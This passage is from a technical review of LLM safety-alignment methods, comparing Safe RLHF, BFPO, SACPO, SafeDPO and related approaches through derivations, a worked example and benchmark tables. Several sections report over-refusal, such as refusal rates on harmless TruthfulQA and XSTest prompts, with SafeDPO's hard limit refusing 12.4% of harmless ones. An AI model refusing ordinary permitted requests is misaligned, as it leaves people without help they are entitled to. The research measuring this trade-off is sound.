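The safety gap is also hard to interpret. Beaver's generative score was 91.23, about 4 points below BFPO's, and its discriminative score was 6.7 points below. Nearly two-thirds of the gap in average safety therefore comes from the discriminative tests, which measure recognition and judgement and probably depend heavily on the base model. The average can also hide large differences in how safely models generate text. Mistral's own instruction-tuned model averaged 71.65, about the same as Beaver, but produced harmless text much less often (79.32%).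 Beaver and BFPO used different base models, helpfulness data and numbers of training rounds, so neither gap can be credited to BFPO's objective.

### A comparison on the same base models

A fairer test came from Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. They trained both methods on PKU-SafeRLHF from the same three base models, as baselines for a method of their own. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 10:

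| Base model | Helpfulness: Safe RLHF | Helpfulness: BFPO | Harmlessness: Safe RLHF | Harmlessness: BFPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.36 | 5.24 | 7.48 | 5.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.94 | 5.42 | 8.44 | 5.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.40 | 4.73 | 8.47 | 5.89 |

Safe RLHF was clearly more harmless on all three, and the Beaver cost model also rated it more harmless. BFPO's responses were still unsafe on average by that model's zero point. Safe RLHF was slightly more helpful on the two Llama models but much less helpful on Mistral-7B. Human volunteers, who ranked answers from four methods, preferred BFPO on helpfulness (a win rate of 52.3% against 31.8%) and Safe RLHF on harmlessness (55.0% against 34.1%).

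Liang and colleagues also measured over-refusal, which Qi and colleagues had not. Safe RLHF refused 21.2% of 817 harmless questions from TruthfulQA, while BFPO refused 6.5%. So Safe RLHF's extra safety came with more over-refusal here.

However, this comparison uses a version of BFPO that Liang and colleagues rewrote as a DPO loss, with the label in the denominator of the coefficient on D. This removes the fixed target. It also changes which pairs get the stronger push early in training. At α = 0.5, a pair with one safe and one unsafe response starts with half the push of a pair with two safe ones, whereas in the original it starts with twice the push. The change probably weakened BFPO's safety training. Plain DPO with a simple rule, which chose the more helpful response only if both were safe, was more harmless than this version of BFPO on all three models, and GPT-4o rated it slightly more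 helpful.

### Does BFPO need under 10% of the resources?

Zhang and colleagues say that BFPO matches the safety of labour-intensive methods with less than 10% of the computation, human prompting and annotation. They don't report computing time for the two models they compare it with, Beaver and Llama 2. Their evidence is that BFPO used one round of training and 30,000 items of data, while Beaver used three rounds and 300,000 items, and Llama 2 used six rounds and 1 million items. The 30,000 leaves out the UltraFeedback items. If they are included, BFPO used 20% as much data as Beaver.

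The claim about computation is still plausible. Using the same 8-billion-parameter model and eight H100 GPUs, Liang and colleagues needed one hour for their version of BFPO and 19 hours for Safe RLHF. BFPO therefore took about 5% of the time, although the safety results were not equal.

The claim about annotation is weaker. BFPO required no new labels in the main experiment because the Peking University group had already labeled PKU-SafeRLHF. A developer working with a new language or a new kind of harm would have to collect labels or rely on a classifier. The run with 1,500 prompts supports the claim better, since software supplied all the new labels, but its prompts also came from PKU-SafeRLHF.

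## Does a Lagrangian constraint do better than a fixed reward weight?

The comparisons with MODPO and BFPO changed the data, the base model or the training algorithm along with the objective, so they don't isolate the effect of the constraint. In theory, adjusting the penalty on harm during training has no advantage over fixing it in advance at the right value. But the right value is hard to know, and few experiments have compared the two approaches under the same conditions.

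### Every limit has a matching weight

Suppose a developer wants the highest average reward, after subtracting the KL penalty, that a model can have while its average cost stays at or below a limit b. With a fixed penalty λ on cost, training instead maximises

E[ R − λ·C − β·log(π/π_ref) ].

As in the derivation of DPO, the best model for this objective, π_λ, gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref·exp((R − λ·C)/β). If the average cost of π_λ is exactly b, then π_λ also solves the constrained problem. Any other model within the limit has an average cost of at most b, so if it also had a higher net reward, it would beat π_λ on the weighted objective. That is impossible because π_λ is the best model for that objective.

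If π_0 is over the cost limit b and some model is strictly under it, there is a value λ* that brings average cost to exactly b, because average cost falls smoothly as λ rises. The rate of fall is the variance of the cost across responses to the same prompt, divided by β. If π_0 already meets the limit, λ* is zero and the constraint does nothing. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves the general version, which allows several constraints at once.

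For example, suppose β = 1 and the reference model gives two responses with equal probability: a refusal with reward 0 and cost −1, and a harmful answer with reward 2 and cost 1. The harmful answer's weighted score exceeds the refusal's by 2 − 2λ, so its probability is σ(2 − 2λ).

| λ | Probability of the harmful answer | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.76 |
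| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.76 |

A limit of zero on average cost therefore gives λ* = 1. Without the KL penalty, both responses would have the same weighted score at λ = 1, so every mixture of them would be equally good, including one that always gives the harmful response.

Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ turns λ into a safety weight of λ/(1 + λ), which can be compared with the weights in MODPO and MORLHF, but also reduces the KL strength from β to β/(1 + λ). With λ = 2 and β = 1, the safety weight is 2/3 and the KL strength is 1/3. If a developer sets the safety weight to 2/3 but leaves the KL strength at 1, the model gives the harmful answer 34% of the time instead of 12%.

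The multiplier can't reach a better trade-off than a fixed weight can, but it finds the weight, λ*, that corresponds to a stated limit. Nobody knows λ* beforehand, because it depends on the units of both scores, the prompts, the reference model and β. A limit such as "average cost at most zero" is also easier to interpret than a weight such as "λ = 1.3". A developer could find λ* by hand, by training at one weight, measuring the cost and trying again, but each attempt takes a full training run. Someone who wants a range of models to choose from, as Zhou and colleagues did with MODPO, has no particular limit to meet and gains little from the multiplier.

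### The test against seven fixed weights

When they introduced Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues also trained models with a constant ν in place of the adaptive multiplier, maximising R − ν·C with ν = 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with Alpaca-7B's. The three highest and two lowest weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. The models with ν = 1 and ν = 2 were more balanced, but Dai and colleagues report that these models still improved less than the Safe RLHF model.

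In theory, a fixed weight should match the Lagrangian constraint when set to the right value, λ*, so something else must explain the gap. The grid had no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so it may have missed λ*. But that would not easily explain a model that does worse on both goals, because a slightly wrong weight should normally gain on one goal some of what it loses on the other.

Training dynamics are a more plausible cause. The theory describes the best possible model, but PPO stops after a few epochs, so the result depends on the path training takes. In the first round of Safe RLHF, λ started at 1 and then moved with the average cost, which may have produced a better model than any constant λ would have in the same number of steps. But Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*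 that with standard updates, the model and λ can circle the solution without settling. In their simplified example, each step moves both slightly further from it. In general, only the average over training is sure to converge, but developers deploy the final model. The paper instead bases each update on a prediction of the next one, and proves that this brings the final model close to the optimum.

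The runs may also have differed in scale, for reasons unrelated to adapting λ. In the 2023 version of Safe RLHF, the KL penalty is β(1 + λ)/2 on the scale of R − λ·C. Dai and colleagues mention no such adjustment for the fixed-weight runs. If those runs used the ordinary β, their KL penalty matched Safe RLHF's at a weight of 1 but was only a third as strong at a weight of 5. Safe RLHF also divides the reward and cost losses by 1 + λ but not the language-modelling loss on the Alpaca data, so at λ = 1 that loss counts for twice as much as it would without the division.

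Finally, the measurements were noisy and indirect. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Safe RLHF study judged helpfulness and safety on the same 83 red-team prompts. If GPT-4 judged responses to those prompts here, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points. Training also optimised R and C rather than GPT-4's verdicts, so two models that tie on R and C could still differ in win rate.

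A better-controlled test would fix the weight ν at the value where the multiplier λ settled and use the same KL penalty in both runs, but Dai and colleagues report no such test. Their experiment shows that the adaptive multiplier beat a short manual search in one setup, which is only weak evidence that fixed weights are inherently worse.

### Solving the constrained problem with a fixed weight

If a single weight is enough, reinforcement learning with a moving multiplier may be unnecessary. Wachi and colleagues built a method on this idea, called SACPO. Their theorem is that the constrained optimum has probabilities proportional to

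π_H·exp(−λ*·C/β),

where π_H is the best model for helpfulness alone. This follows from the formula for π_λ, because exp((R − λ·C)/β) splits into a factor for reward and a factor for cost. So a developer can train for helpfulness with KL strength β, take the result as the new reference model, and train for safety with strength β/λ*. In the example above, training for helpfulness gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.88, and training for safety with β/λ = 1 brings it back to 0.50. The order shouldn't matter in theory.

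Both steps of SACPO can use DPO, and each can use a different dataset. SACPO doesn't update λ, because Wachi and colleagues found that repeated training is slow and that estimates of a language model's safety are too noisy to guide updates to λ. Instead, they tried a range of values for β/λ. SACPO therefore starts from a constraint but is, in practice, a fixed-weight method.

Wachi and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B on the version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 pairs and compared the resulting models with the three released Beaver models, using GPT-4 to judge each one against Alpaca-7B. With DPO for both the helpfulness and safety steps, SACPO had higher win rates than the Beaver models on both measures, even though Beaver-v2 and v3 were trained on more and better data. The order of the steps mostly made little difference, but there was a clear gap at one setting. Results were much worse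 when the safety step used KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, instead of DPO.

The team tested helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval and safety on the 83 red-team prompts. They used separate prompts because most real requests are harmless and because, in early tests on shared prompts, GPT-4 had rated Beaver-v2 and a model trained only for safety as more helpful than the researchers thought they were. GPT-4's bias towards safer models may also have affected the seven-weight experiment, where it could have improved a safer model's results for both helpfulness and safety.

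Huang and colleagues keep the stated limit but compute λ* before training. They sample responses from the reference model, score them, and find the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

D(λ) = β·E[ ln E_ref[ exp((R − λ·(C − b))/β) ] ],

where the inner average is over the reference model's responses to one prompt and the outer one is over prompts. This is a convex function of one number, so the calculation is cheap, and a single DPO-style training run follows. In the example, D is lowest at λ = 1, as it should be. With 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, the calculation predicted the safety gains of the trained models well. Those gains came from the Beaver scorers that had also labelled the training data, however. When Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, a paper on a rival method, retrained the version that uses reward and cost models and scored it with other Beaver models, only 40% to 50%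 of its responses were harmless.

### What a limit on average cost permits

Safe RLHF limits only the average cost, so safe answers can offset harmful ones. In the example, the model at λ = 1 meets the limit of zero exactly but gives the harmful answer half the time. If the refusal had a cost of −3, the same limit would permit harmful answers 75% of the time. Safe RLHF also averages over prompts, so very safe answers to harmless questions can offset dangerous answers to other questions.

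Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*. They trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF with Safe RLHF and with their own method, GAPO, which rescales the gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness and then computes an update intended to improve both. They scored the results with the same Beaver reward and cost models used in training, and measured harmlessness as the negative of average cost.

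| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.24% |
| PPO, helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.88% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.35% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.82% |

The starting model's average cost was already below zero, although about 31% of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF left that share almost unchanged. Li and colleagues suspect that λ fell quickly because the model was already close to the limit, which is how the algorithm should behave. A stricter limit would have been a fairer test. But the loose limit wouldn't fully explain the results, because it should leave more room for helpfulness, and GAPO was also more helpful than Safe RLHF. The Safe RLHF run probably stopped well short of its own optimum.

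Li and colleagues compared ordinary MORLHF with a version of GAPO that accepts user-set weights. The GAPO version did better in most cases at balanced weights (0.4 and 0.6 on helpfulness), while MORLHF did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. The GAPO version scales both gradients to the same length before weighting them, so the method of combining the goals seems to matter as well as the weights.

A fixed penalty can enforce a stated limit too, if it applies only above the limit. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

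E[R] − λ·max(E[C] − b, 0),

along with the usual KL penalty. In the example, any fixed λ above 1 gives exactly the constrained optimum: below the limit, training pursues reward alone, and above it the penalty outweighs the extra reward. The developer needs only a λ that is large enough, not the exact λ*. Pandit and colleagues prove that if rewards never exceed R_max in size, setting λ to at least R_max/ε keeps average cost within ε of the limit.

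Despite its name, the method certifies only the average cost, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge. Their cost model does help with the offsetting problem, because it is a classifier that scores answers from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). A refusal therefore can't receive a negative cost that offsets a harmful answer. If the classifier is accurate and confident, a limit of 0.1 means that at most roughly 10% of answers are harmful. Human evaluators preferred the method to existing baselines in about 60% of comparisons, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The team changed the cost model and the penalty together, so it is unclear from this result which of them helped.

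### A limit on every response

SafeDPO requires every response to be safe, restoring the constraint that Safe RLHF relaxed. The best model under that constraint gives unsafe responses zero probability and ranks the safe ones by helpfulness as usual, so in the example it always refuses.

The per-response rule is closer to a huge fixed penalty on the yes/no label "unsafe" than to a very large weight on cost. Kim and colleagues prove that the rule and the penalty coincide as the penalty grows without bound. Suppose there were also a safe, useful answer with reward 1.5 and cost −0.5. The per-response rule would favour it over the refusal, because both are safe and the useful answer has the higher reward. A weighted sum would favour the refusal once λ exceeded 3, because the refusal has a lower cost.

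To train the model, they edit the helpfulness pairs and then run DPO:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two.
- If both are unsafe, they drop the pair.

SafeDPO has an optional margin that pushes safe and unsafe responses further apart. It drops pairs in which both responses are unsafe, whereas BFPO keeps them and favours the less helpful response. Dropping them fits the theory, since neither response should ever appear, but training then does nothing to make those particular responses less likely. The guarantee applies to the ideal model, and a trained one can still produce unsafe text. About 97% of SafeDPO's responses were harmless according to the Beaver cost model.

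Kim and colleagues retrained Safe RLHF from the same starting model and on the same 30,000-pair dataset as SafeDPO, using the official code with a smaller batch size. This comparison is better controlled than those with the released Beaver models. Five people rated two responses from each model to 100 test questions. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful, compared with 93.2% and 49.7% for Safe RLHF. The two methods performed about equally well, but SafeDPO needs no reward model, cost model or reinforcement learning.

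Safe RLHF's lead depended on the automatic scorer. The first-round Beaver models, which closely resemble the scorers that trained Safe RLHF, gave it 10 out of 10 for helpfulness and gave SafeDPO 1.3. The lead disappeared when the later Beaver models or GPT-4 were the judges. Experiments that score Safe RLHF with its own training signal probably overstate its performance.

The methods did differ on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 harmless ones that look dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. GPT-5.1 judged the answers.

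| Method | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness only | 14.5% | 0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SACPO | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

Safe RLHF gave 31 harmful answers and SafeDPO gave none, but SafeDPO refused 31 harmless prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the hard limit, which leaves no room for error on borderline prompts. They ran Safe RLHF with its original settings, and a stricter cost limit might also have made it give fewer harmful answers and refuse more harmless prompts.

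SACPO and Safe RLHF differ by only three unsafe prompts and two harmless ones. This is close to the tie that theory predicts between a fixed weight and an adaptive multiplier, although the training was not identical because Kim and colleagues used the released SACPO model.
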